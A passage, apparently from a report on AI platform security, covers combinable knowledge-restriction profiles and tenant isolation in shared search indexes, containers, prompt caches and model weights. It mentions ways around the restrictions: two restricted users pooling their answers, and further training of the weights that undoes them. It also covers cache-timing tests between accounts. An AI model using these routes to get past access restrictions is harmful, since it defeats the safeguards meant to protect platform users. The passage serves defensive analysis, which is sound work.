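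Profiles can be combined. Suppose the first three levels are (10, 4, 10) in a profile that restricts biology and (7, 10, 10) in one that restricts chemistry. Someone with both restrictions gets the lower number in each position, (7, 4, 10). If one person has the biology restriction, another has the chemistry restriction, and they share their answers, the paper models their combined access with the higher numbers, (10, 10, 10), the same as the unrestricted model. This breaks no rule, because each subject was open to one of them, but a platform has to consider such groups when it assigns profiles.

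The researchers prove that adding restrictions keeps a forbidden subject suppressed if lowering a level never makes the model better at that subject. They measured exceptions to this assumption, so the proof doesn't guarantee suppression in an individual case. They have no similar proof for usefulness, and profiles that each do little harm can damage the model badly when combined. The profiles also did much worse on held-out questions than on those used to choose them. The reduction in forbidden knowledge shrank by half or more, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. The experiments used models with 1.7 billion parameters and assumed that users could see only outputs. Someone able to train the weights further could undo the restrictions.

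Neither design hides the profit margin in the project channel, because any model, restricted or not, can read "22" if it is in the window. Both designs also set permissions for one request at a time. When all three people will read the reply, the platform has to decide whose setting to use, and the cautious choice is the most restrictive one.

### Who can set and check these boundaries

The party that runs the shared layer often doesn't know who the tenants are. Fahey describes the result as a gap in responsibility. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks separated organisations as promised, and OpenRouter forwarded requests as promised, but only OpenRouter knew that one organisation contained many unrelated users. He recommends that a gateway send an identifier for each user and that the provider keep a separate cache for each identifier. OpenAI's prompt cache key setting only influences which server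 handles a request, so two users with different keys can still reach the same server and share a cache.

*Where the Savings Go* (2026) advises giving each "trust domain" a separate salt, "with the boundary drawn by the layer that knows it". The builder of an application with business customers knows the boundary but usually cannot change the provider's cache. A builder that runs its own models has more control, and vLLM's security documentation has a section on cache salting.

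| Shared layer | Who can set the boundary | How someone can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search index | Application builder | Store a distinctive test record in one account and search for it from another |
| Code containers | Provider | Try to pass harmless data between two test accounts, with the provider's permission |
| Prompt cache | Provider, using tenant identities from the builder | Compare timing and cached-token counts between two accounts |
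| Model weights | Whoever runs the model | Inspect the operator's record of which components ran |

Customers have the least control and can test only some of this from outside. Gu and colleagues estimate that one of their larger cache tests used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44, so a business customer could afford to repeat it. A negative result would not prove isolation, because it covers only the models and routes tested. No similar test can show whether a private expert ran, because the public part of the model may give the same answer. A customer needs the provider's logs, or an auditor who can read them, to find out.

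Customers can also reduce their exposure. OpenRouter customers can supply their own provider keys, though they lose some convenience and discounts. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company with an organisation-wide cache create separate organisations for groups of employees who shouldn't share information. eSecurity Planet recommends limiting the damage from flaws like the one in ChatGPT by disconnecting services the assistant doesn't need and using the "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts.

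An application builder can follow the NCSC's advice not to rely solely on built-in safeguards by enforcing the tenant condition in the database and giving each session only the access its task needs. Neither step requires knowing how the provider isolates its containers. For the prompt cache, however, the builder needs the provider to state who shares an entry and to offer a way to separate the builder's customers.
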